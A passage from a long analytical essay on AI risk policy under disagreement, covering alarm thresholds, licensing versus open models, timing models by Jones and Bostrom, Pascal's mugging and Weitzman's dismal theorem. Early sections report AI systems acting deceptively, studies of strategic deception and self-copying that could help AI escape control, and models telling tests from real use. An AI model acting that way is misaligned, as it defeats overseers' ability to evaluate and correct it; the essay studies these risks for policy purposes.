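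People can also relax a threshold that they never wrote down. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a promise that someone might have made in 2020, to pause AI development if a system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' aims. The post argues that AI systems have since done these things or come close, and that development has continued. It proposes honouring the promises that people would have made. But such promises are easy to think of in hindsight, and nobody signed this one. The example is more useful as a warning that behaviour that sounds alarming in advance may seem ordinary when it first appears in a weak system.

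### When nobody can tell whether the alarm has sounded

Anthropic expected its thresholds to create agreement about the risks, because it could show governments and other developers when a model had passed a test for dangerous capabilities. Instead, its models entered what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

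More than nine months after the Level 3 safeguards took effect, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for developers to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

In the licensing example, it is clear whether the warning sign has appeared. When evidence is ambiguous, someone has to decide how much is enough to count as a warning sign. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguished between measures that take effect when new evidence of risk appears and measures that require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. While the evidence remains ambiguous, the first approach leads to no action and the second to full precautions.

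The optimist and the pessimist will want different rules for unclear cases. Suppose the government makes the alarm more sensitive, so that the chance of a timely warning rises from 80% to 95%, but the chance of a false alarm rises from 2% to 20%. The law's value to the pessimist rises from 14.3 to 15.7. Its value to the optimist falls from 0.3 to −1.4, so the optimist withdraws. For each extra percentage point of false alarms, the optimist needs 16.5 more points of timely warning in return, while the pessimist needs only 0.4. Their disagreement about the odds of disaster therefore returns when they decide where to set the trigger. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, which means acting when tests suggest that a tripwire is near. That is sensible if tests are unreliable, but the wider the buffer, the worse the law is for the optimist.

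Some dangers may never produce clear evidence in time. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They judged the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality rather than an estimate of probability. No study scored highly on whether its findings would apply outside the laboratory. A realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be too risky for any responsible researcher to run.

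The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so even this careful review leaves out newer, more capable models. METR reports that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish more often between tests and real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Some legal triggers depend on the computing power used to train a model, but developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on a question, so a dangerous model might stay below the legal threshold.

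All this makes a timely alarm less likely, which strengthens the pessimist's case for acting before one comes. But it does not show that acting early would help. If researchers cannot tell how dangerous a model is, regulators will also struggle to tell which restrictions would make it safer.

Even a clear warning sign might not persuade everyone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, learning whether AI had developed dangerous capabilities by 2030 would barely have narrowed the gap between the two sides' risk estimates. A warning sign would have to be far more informative than that to raise the optimist's estimate from 1% to 29%.

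### Being ready to act

A government can see a clear warning sign and still respond too late. Bengio and colleagues note that the most capable AI systems improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. An agreement to pass a licensing law after a warning sign appears is therefore much less useful than a law that has already been passed and takes effect when the sign appears.

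Officials also need to know in advance who will act, and with what powers, money and expertise. When Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against crisis scenarios, they judged that in the great majority of cases a government could not use the capability in time without specific preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. Their ratings are preliminary, but a response could stall if, for example, no agency had the legal power to order a cloud provider to shut down a runaway system.

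Mengesha and colleagues also want governments to be able to check and enforce developers' own commitments. Developers publish substantially different thresholds, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

A conditional promise is a little more expensive than it first appears, because preparation costs money even if the alarm never sounds. The licensing example left this cost out. The optimist gained less than 0.3 units from the alarm law, and should reject it if staying ready costs more than that gain. The pessimist would pay almost 3.3 units for readiness before preferring immediate licensing. Policies that both already want may cover some of the cost. A regulator that already receives incident reports under a transparency law such as California's SB 53 has a better chance of noticing a warning while there is still time to act on it.

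## When a protective policy adds risks of its own

A fire insurance premium makes a householder slightly poorer, but it doesn't make a fire more likely. Some AI policies, however, can add risks of their own. A licensing law might keep a dangerous system away from careless people, but it might also help a small group to dominate everyone else. Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle, that precautions carry risks too, therefore applies to the insurance argument.

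In the example with four policies, licensing loses 10 units in an ordinary future and saves 60 in a dangerous one, so it beats doing nothing only if the probability of a dangerous future is above 10/70, or about 14%. The optimist's estimate is below that and the pessimist's is above it, so their choice depends on who is right about the odds. The insurance argument was meant to avoid having to settle that question.

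A large enough loss can make up for a small probability, but not if the policy might cause a catastrophe itself. Suppose a policy removes a share e of the risk of an AI catastrophe but adds a probability r of another disaster just as bad, such as a permanent dictatorship. If either disaster means a loss of L, the policy does more good than harm when e × p × L is greater than r × L. The loss cancels out, which leaves

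p > r / e

So whether the policy is worth adopting doesn't depend on how terrible the disasters are. If the policy removes a tenth of the AI risk and adds half a percentage point of the new risk, the break-even credence is 5%. The total risk falls from 30% to 27.5% for the pessimist but rises from 1% to 1.4% for the optimist. The optimist could support the policy only if it added less than 0.1 percentage points, and nobody can estimate a political risk that precisely.

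### Nonproliferation or open models

Narayanan and Kapoor think this problem affects much of AI policy. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that compromise, the natural approach for policymakers, is "unlikely to work". Humanity would have to unite and put AI under central control to defend itself against a superintelligence. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people who use AI for terrorism, for cyberwar, to undermine democracy or to exploit others. The defence against them is to keep power from becoming concentrated, which often means making powerful AI widely available. Nonproliferation might contain a superintelligence but make these dangers worse, while open models might reduce them but make a superintelligence harder to contain.

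The example shows how a compromise can go wrong. Compared with doing nothing, support for open models gains 5 units in an ordinary future and loses 20 in a dangerous one, so it is worthwhile only for someone who puts the chance of a dangerous future below 20%. Suppose a half-measure averaged the effects of licensing and support for open models. It would lose 2.5 units in an ordinary future and save 20 in a dangerous one. The optimist would rather do nothing, and whatever chance a person gives to a dangerous future, at least one of the two original policies would suit them as well as the half-measure or better.

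A badly designed compromise could be worse than doing nothing for both the optimist and the pessimist. Suppose a law licenses AI companies but exempts open models, which soon catch up. The country then carries the burden of licensing without containing anything. It loses 5 units in an ordinary future and another 20 in a dangerous one.

However, a narrow measure may do much better than the average. Requiring a licence only for the few most powerful models might lose 1 unit in an ordinary future and save 40 in a dangerous one, so the break-even credence is about 2.4%. The optimist would still refuse, but someone whose credence is 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would accept. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about compromise is therefore too broad. It is right about measures that make AI safer only by concentrating power, and they themselves make exceptions for transparency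 and research on risks.

They also doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods. States and wealthy companies can easily afford to train advanced models, and the cost keeps falling. Governments would need ever stricter controls and unprecedented international cooperation to contain the same abilities.

In their view, even successful enforcement would leave society fragile. When thousands of products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone leaked a restricted model, a country that had relied on keeping it scarce would have few other defences. Only employees of a few companies would have the access needed for serious safety research. Developers might also let AI systems make more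 safety decisions and read more of their users' data, which would give those systems more of the power that people feared.

### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI has so far looked like a normal technology in the economy, but he disagrees with them about the danger. In May 2026, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and the number and wages of radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable, were rising. Thompson then asks what would follow if AI began to improve itself, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks has a 60% chance of happening by 2028. Thompson concludes that AI is abnormal, because even its developers don't know which dangerous abilities will emerge, and that the government may need "extraordinary regulations" to keep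 some products off the market.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they had never relied on slow adoption to protect people from misuse. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, but an attacker can use it at once. Safety from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

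They then explained what makes a government intervention extraordinary. It is more so the more of these features it has:

- It restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet.
- It restricts people other than those who would do the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

A licensing law passed by Congress would have the first two features but not the third. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule such measures out, but they want a stronger justification for them.

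Kapoor and Narayanan's main worry is that restrictions meant to contain AI would have to keep growing. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no such bottleneck for AI. Rivals can match the best models within months, so a government serious about containment would have to restrict open models and even paid access to closed ones. It might then require approval for each release or limit where researchers can work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

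American history gives Kapoor and Narayanan some support. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on posting bomb-making instructions online, which Congress later passed in a much narrower form. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read encrypted messages. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. On the other side, they acknowledge that the public accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

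They recommend resilience instead of restrictions. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. Governments could pay experts to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and require closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In 2025 they wrote that automated detection of software flaws tends to favour defenders, but they now sound less confident, saying that AI might upset that balance and that poorly defended institutions will be at real risk. They have also softened towards some restrictions. In 2025 they listed export controls among the nonproliferation policies that governments should reject, but in the reply they call controls on chips a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree. They also accept that testing models before release, if done well, could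 give defenders time to prepare.

That last concession matters more than they allow. They argue that resilience should come first because nonproliferation can gain only a few months. But resilience takes time to build, and they admit that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on transparency and audits, which both camps support. A few months' warning helps a hospital most when its defences are weak. Their reply also deals mainly with human attackers. Better screening of DNA orders would help against a terrorist who uses AI, but it would do less to reassure someone who fears losing control of the AI itself.

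### The case for restricting access

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, defend nonproliferation by distinguishing between governments and terrorists. Governments can deter one another because each has a great deal to lose. Terrorists are less predictable, so it is safer to deny them the means to do harm. Governments with little else in common have long cooperated to keep nuclear material, chemical ingredients and dangerous germs away from terrorists.

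The three authors propose similar controls for AI. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences, and officials would track each chip's location. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft and block dangerous requests, as companies that make DNA refuse orders for known pathogens. The authors reject the alternative of releasing American models openly and selling chips to anyone who can pay. They don't believe AI favours defenders, and they say export controls have helped make catastrophes with weapons of mass destruction rare.

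They reply to Kapoor and Narayanan that AI does have a bottleneck. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and chips are physical objects that officials can count. They report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests.

This is a good argument for controlling chips now, but it gets weaker every year. Suppose the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability halves each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,000 in five years, which would be far easier to smuggle. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb hasn't shrunk like that. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so chip controls do little once someone has published the weights.

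Hendrycks and colleagues also answer the charge that nonproliferation concentrates power. They oppose any attempt by one country to build superintelligence first and dominate the rest, and they expect rival governments to prevent it by threatening to sabotage the project. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It might protect countries from one another, but it wouldn't protect citizens from their own government or from a few dominant companies, which is what worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

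Deterrence through sabotage can involve anything from spying and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and a government could mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Proposed safeguards against this include clear warnings, remote data centres and inspections. Even so, anyone who adopts the whole strategy to prevent an AI disaster has to consider how much it adds to the risk of war.

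### What people lose by waiting

Restrictions on AI can also do harm by delaying its benefits. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop it, rather than how much to spend on safety.

In the simpler of two models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), consumption grows by 10% for every year that people use advanced AI, but each year also carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times their yearly consumption. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained from growth. As people become richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

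With logarithmic utility, they reach that point only after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and they have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the total risk is 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and people should not start at all. So if two people with logarithmic utility disagree only about whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%, the one who believes it is 1% would accept a one in three chance of extinction, and the other would not accept any.

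In Jones's second model, people decide once whether to adopt an AI that may kill everyone immediately. If it doesn't, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, and the AI may also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. These are the highest risks of extinction that people should accept:

| Relative risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
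| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life, unlike extra income, keeps its value as people get richer. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With Jones's discounting, those lifespans count as 50 and 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is as good as a certain 50, so longer life alone justifies a risk of about 25%.

The optimist would adopt the AI in all six cases. The pessimist, who puts the risk at 30%, would adopt it only in the top row, but comes very close when the coefficient is 2 and AI halves the death rate. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would adopt it at coefficients of 2 and 3 only if it brought the medical benefits. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about adopting AI if only one of them expects medical advances such as a cure for cancer.

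Concern for future generations doesn't by itself determine how much risk is acceptable in this model either. If AI only makes people richer, giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because everyone born later would live longer too. In a set of slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) asks whether entrepreneurs are less risk averse than other people. If so, that might help explain why some developers continue despite their own warnings.

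The medical result depends on crediting AI with the whole fall in the death rate. If ordinary research, or AI systems too weak to threaten humanity, would find many of the same cures a little later, people gain less by taking the risk. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until researchers have made AI safer. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the analysis in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A correction to its code in August 2025 revealed cases in which pausing was best.

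### Risky surgery

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to existential risk, now emphasizes the harm that waiting could do. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Around 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might prevent most of those deaths. The analysis includes only people who are already alive.

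Bostrom begins by assuming that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is not a recommendation, because it assumes that the only alternative is never to build superintelligence. Bostrom next allows people to wait while researchers reduce the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

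(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk from AI. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40 and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk is down to about 19%. The optimist would launch immediately, and the pessimist would wait about four and a half years.

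However, an annual death rate of 1 in 40 is too high for such a short wait. Bostrom chose it so that people would live another 40 years on average, but most of those deaths are decades away. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. With that rate in the formula, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%. The optimist would still launch at once, but the pessimist would wait up to 15 years, or somewhat less because today's population would age and die faster during the wait. Someone who puts the risk at 16%, the mean in the 2023 survey, would also wait, but with Bostrom's death rate they would launch immediately.

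Bostrom's more detailed models allow for discounting, a better quality of life and some risk aversion. In many of them, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes late because researchers can make the fastest progress on safety once they have the actual system to study.

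The paper doesn't endorse any particular policy, partly because a real pause could go wrong in many ways. Development might move to secret projects or less careful countries, or a government might exempt its own military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, and AI could advance dangerously fast when the pause ends. The authorities might keep the powers they acquired to enforce the pause, or the pause might become permanent. Bostrom is less worried about a leading developer that uses its head start to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But that lead is now a few months at most, which leaves little time for the pause that is optimal in the models.

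### Objections to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks AI developers need the public's consent, just as a surgeon needs a patient's. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, whom Bostrom had emphasised in earlier work. And he doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

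When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that it ignores much of what living people want, which may include happy lives for their children, the continuation of humanity, or a world they still understand. Bostrom replied that the paper examines one part of ethics and that its viewpoint isn't the one he would endorse overall. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means the paper's launch dates shouldn't be taken as advice.

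Other commenters pointed out that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. One complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life greatly without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such medicine would justify a longer wait but notes that progress has been slow. The missing estimate matters because the surgery comparison assumes that the patient will die without the operation. If a safer treatment may be available in 20 years, a young patient has good reason to wait.

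The demand for consent applies to long delays too, because a ban imposes a risk on people who may never have agreed to it, including patients who might die before a cure arrives. According to Bostrom, people who are old, ill or poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable do. Jones likewise finds that people with low incomes should accept more risk, because extra income would improve their lives more. Two people with the same P(doom) can therefore want different policies because one of them has longer to live.

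### When the pessimist wants to go faster

People often weigh the chance that AI destroys humanity against the chance that it makes life wonderful. This comparison is right only if the alternative is to give up advanced AI for good. If a slower or better-planned approach could bring the same benefits with less danger, the current approach may be a bad choice even for someone with high hopes for AI and a low P(doom).

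Suppose the optimist believes that one more year of safety work would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%. Around 0.8% of people would die during that year, but the work would reduce everyone's risk of death by 0.9 percentage points, so the optimist should narrowly favour the delay. The pessimist, who puts the risk at 30%, may believe that slowing the leading companies would only let more reckless ones overtake them, raising the risk to 35%. In that case, the pessimist should oppose the delay. These positions are the reverse of what their estimates of the risk suggest, because the optimist has more confidence that delay would reduce it.

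The optimist can still justify only a limited delay. If success would end most deaths and only people now alive count, a delay of more than about 15 months would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the whole 1% risk. A pessimist who trusted the alternative could justify waiting for decades.

People who all take the danger seriously can disagree in a similar way. Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 80%, and both have asked for more safety research for years. Then someone proposes worldwide control of the computing power used for AI, which would halve that risk but add a 10% chance of permanent tyranny. By the earlier formula, the break-even credence is 20%. The first person would oppose the proposal because it raises their estimate of the total risk from 10% to 15%, while the second would support it because it lowers theirs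 from 80% to 50%.

They may also disagree about the 10%. People who trust governments will expect courts and elections to keep the new powers in check, while those who don't may fear surveillance that no later government will give up, or think that officials would be worse than companies at making AI safe. P(doom) doesn't measure these disagreements, but they can matter more to the decision than the gap between 10% and 80%.

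The two allies could still agree on something narrower. Suppose a law would remove a fifth of the AI risk. The ally who puts that risk at 10% should support the law if it adds less than two percentage points of other, equally serious risks, while the ally who puts it at 80% would tolerate up to sixteen. To stay allies, they would do better to work on expiry dates, judicial review and limits on what the regulator may control than to keep arguing about the odds of disaster.

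## Very small probabilities and very large losses

In most of the examples, the least worried person has been the optimist, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, but many people put it far lower. The break-even formula, p > C / (e × L), seems to apply to them too, because a larger loss makes up for a smaller probability.

At $10 million per American life, spending 1% of American output for ten years to remove a tenth of the risk broke even at a credence of about 0.9%. If extinction is a thousand times as bad as that valuation implies, because it also prevents all future generations from existing, the break-even credence falls to about one in 116,000. The sceptics who refused the policy at a credence of 0.12% should then accept it. If L has no limit, anyone with a credence above zero should accept the policy.

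The same reasoning that seems to fully support the insurance argument would also require people to pay any price for protection against dangers that nobody takes seriously.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 simulated people if refused. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers, and even the far smaller 3^^^3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers tall. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but any ordinary tiny probability multiplied by 3^^^^3 still leaves an unimaginable number of expected deaths. The stranger can raise the stakes enormously by adding a few symbols, which makes the story only slightly less likely. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt their own understanding of rationality than pay, but worried that an AI built to calculate expected utility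 would lack that reluctance.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that this is true and that the mugger will keep a promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for the wallet, an expected gain of 100 days in exchange for one. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

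In Pascal's mugging, the mugger learns the probability first and then names a prize large enough to outweigh it. Someone promoting a protective policy could likewise name a loss large enough to outweigh its low probability.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. In insurance terms, the question is about e, which is zero if paying is as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it. The size of the loss then makes no difference. Another commenter answered that people keep their word more often than chance. That slightly favours paying, and a large enough loss will magnify even a slight difference. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, nevertheless thought there were good arguments that paying does not have the higher expected utility, and that projects to improve the long-term future differ from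 the mugger's offer.

### Fanaticism and the alternatives

Philosophers call "fanaticism" the view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough prize is better than a certain benefit, however good. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, also considers versions about bad outcomes, which are closer to insurance. On such a view, it is worth accepting any certain loss to remove any chance of a large enough loss.

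Few people find this view attractive, but Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting it is worse. Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. One is certain to save a life from malaria. The other funds research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson shares the intuition that funding the research is a bad choice but doesn't trust it, because people judge small probabilities poorly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The experiment is good evidence that people neglect risks of 1%, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to neglect risks of one in 10 quadrillion.

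A stronger argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* retells a story in which the devil visits someone with one year to live and offers ten happy years with a probability of 99.9%, and immediate death otherwise. The next offer is a hundred years, at a probability only 0.1% lower. Each offer looks better than the one before, but after accepting some 50,000 of them, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving. To avoid this result, they must either refuse a trade that looks as good as the others or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

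Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, so Pascal keeps the wallet. But the answer then depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose they ignore anything less likely than one in a million, and researchers describe 10,000 separate ways in which AI could kill everyone, each with a probability of one in two million. Every scenario falls below the threshold, but together they amount to a 0.5% risk, as high as the householder's yearly risk of fire. Adding the scenarios together first would solve this case, but people would then need a rule for which possibilities to add together. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule leads back to fanatical choices or to circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

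Another alternative is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be, but near the limit people must then refuse to accept even a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for a vastly larger prize. Kosonen shows that fanatics also face a problem, since they may pay to keep a gamble they could have kept for free, and considers the debate unresolved.

For public policy, a limit on the loss seems the least bad choice. The earlier calculations already had one, because they valued each American life at $10 million and gave no weight to people not yet born. With 340 million Americans, removing a tenth of the risk is worth the following amounts:

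| Credence in disaster | Value of removing a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|
| 1% (the optimist) | $3.4 trillion |
| 0.12% (the sceptics' median) | $410 billion |
| One in a million | $340 million |
| One in 10 quadrillion (Pascal's credence in the mugger) | 3 cents |

If the possible loss is limited, the spending that the insurance argument can justify shrinks in proportion to a person's credence in disaster, with no single cutoff at which the argument fails. Someone who puts the odds at one in a million should still support a modest research programme, but not a costly law.

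### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar difficulty without any magic powers. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much people would give up today for one extra unit of consumption that they are sure to have in the future. The reasoning behind the "dismal theorem" runs as follows:

1. Set today's consumption at 1 and call future consumption C. The extra unit matters more if people turn out to be poor. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, it is worth 1/C², which is 100 if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level and 10,000 if it falls to a hundredth.
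2. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve and people know how wide the curve is. Extreme poverty is then so unlikely that the average value of the extra unit is finite.
3. In reality, people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this uncertainty gives a distribution with fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls off much more slowly.
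4. Far out in the tail, doubling the fall in the logarithm of C might make a disaster 1,000 times less likely, but it squares the value of the extra unit. For large enough disasters, the increase in value always outweighs the fall in probability, so the average is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them removes the problem.
5. Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. This minimum depends on λ, the value of survival as a multiple of consumption. As λ rises without limit, so does the amount people would give up today.

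Weitzman suggests a λ of about 100 for an individual life and presumably much more for civilisation. With relative risk aversion of 2, his utility function implies that people would give up a share pλ / (1 + pλ) of their consumption to avoid a life-ending catastrophe with probability p. In his example, with a risk of 0.5% and a λ of 1,000, they would give up 83% of their consumption.

| Chance of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 1 million |
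|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 99.7% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |

When λ is large enough, the optimist and the pessimist agree to give up almost everything, but only because the probability of disaster then has almost no effect on how much they would give up. The share the optimist would give up also rises from 50% to 91% between two values of λ that nobody can choose between with confidence.

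Weitzman did not conclude that societies should spend all they have on preventing climate change, and admitted not knowing how much extra caution the theorem justifies. Weitzman (2011) later expressed far more commitment to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technicalities. The main idea is that analysts should not ignore a possible catastrophe just because its probability is small and hard to measure. Weitzman held that, other things being equal, vaguer probabilities make the danger more serious. Narayanan and Kapoor drew nearly the opposite lesson about AI. They want governments to leave AI risk estimates out of policy because the estimates are so vague.

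### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, an economist known for models of climate policy, accepted the mathematics but disputed two assumptions. One is that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. The other is that the tails are fat enough for the result to hold. Evidence from ancient climates puts an upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases, and past economic disasters do not seem to follow a distribution with a tail that fat.

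Weitzman disputes a different assumption. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis takes for granted that analysts know the distribution well enough to cut off its far end without changing the answer. Setting a limit on the loss removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on the limit. Nordhaus is more convincing about infinite losses, since no real society behaves as if it would pay any amount to avoid any chance of ruin. But Weitzman is right that a finite limit can leave the answer very uncertain, as the table shows.

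Nordhaus illustrates a practical test with rules on how far buildings must stand from an earthquake fault. Officials might start by planning for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then repeat the analysis for ones ten times rarer, and so on. If the best distance stops changing, they can stop. If it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 and then to 1,000, the rarest events dominate the decision and there is no best policy. An official could test an AI policy in the same way, by adding rarer and worse disasters and checking whether the recommended budget stops changing.

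Nordhaus also notes that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect spending on asteroid defence. The same is true of AI disasters that no available measure would make less likely, because e is then zero.

### Vast benefits

If the possible loss is unlimited, the possible benefits may be too, and growth in consumption or in the number of happy lives could then justify risking extinction. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the preference for caution can disappear once utility has no upper limit, because the abundance AI produces may outweigh the loss of humanity's future.

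Suppose a law would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point but also lower the chance of a wonderful future by one in a billion. If that future is more than 10 million times as good as extinction is bad, the law does more harm than good. An enthusiast for AI can always imagine a future that good, and an opponent can answer with a fate worse than extinction. The result then depends on who names the larger number, and neither the optimist's 1% nor the pessimist's 30% affects it.

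### Many dangers and one budget

An AI disaster is one of several unlikely catastrophes that people might want to prevent. Weitzman's 2009 list included biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. If a hundred such dangers each justified spending 1% of output, nothing would be left for anything else. Treating every loss as infinite makes this worse, because there is then no reason to spend more on one danger than on another.

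Weitzman ranked some of the dangers by how much people know about them. The risk from asteroids is well understood, and a huge impact in the next two centuries is thousands of times less likely than a climate cataclysm, which Weitzman put at roughly 1%. Genetically modified crops worried Weitzman less than climate change because countless mutations have already occurred in nature. These comparisons help, but anyone setting a budget also has to consider what the money would achieve.

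A policy can pass a break-even test without being the best use of the money, so when the losses are similar, governments should rank programmes by how much risk each removes per dollar. Suppose two programmes cost the same. One would remove a fifth of a 2% risk from pandemics, or 0.4 percentage points, and the other would remove a tenth of the risk from AI, which is 0.1 points by the optimist's estimate and 3 points by the pessimist's. Both people may think each programme is worth its cost, but if there is money for only one, the optimist will choose pandemics and the pessimist AI.

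### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Courts have already been asked to consider a very unlikely danger with an enormous possible loss. In the 2000s, the European physics laboratory CERN built the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around in which beams of particles collide at nearly the speed of light. Some physicists hoped it would produce microscopic black holes, which they expected to evaporate at once. A few critics feared that the black holes would survive and swallow the Earth, and some sued to stop the machine.

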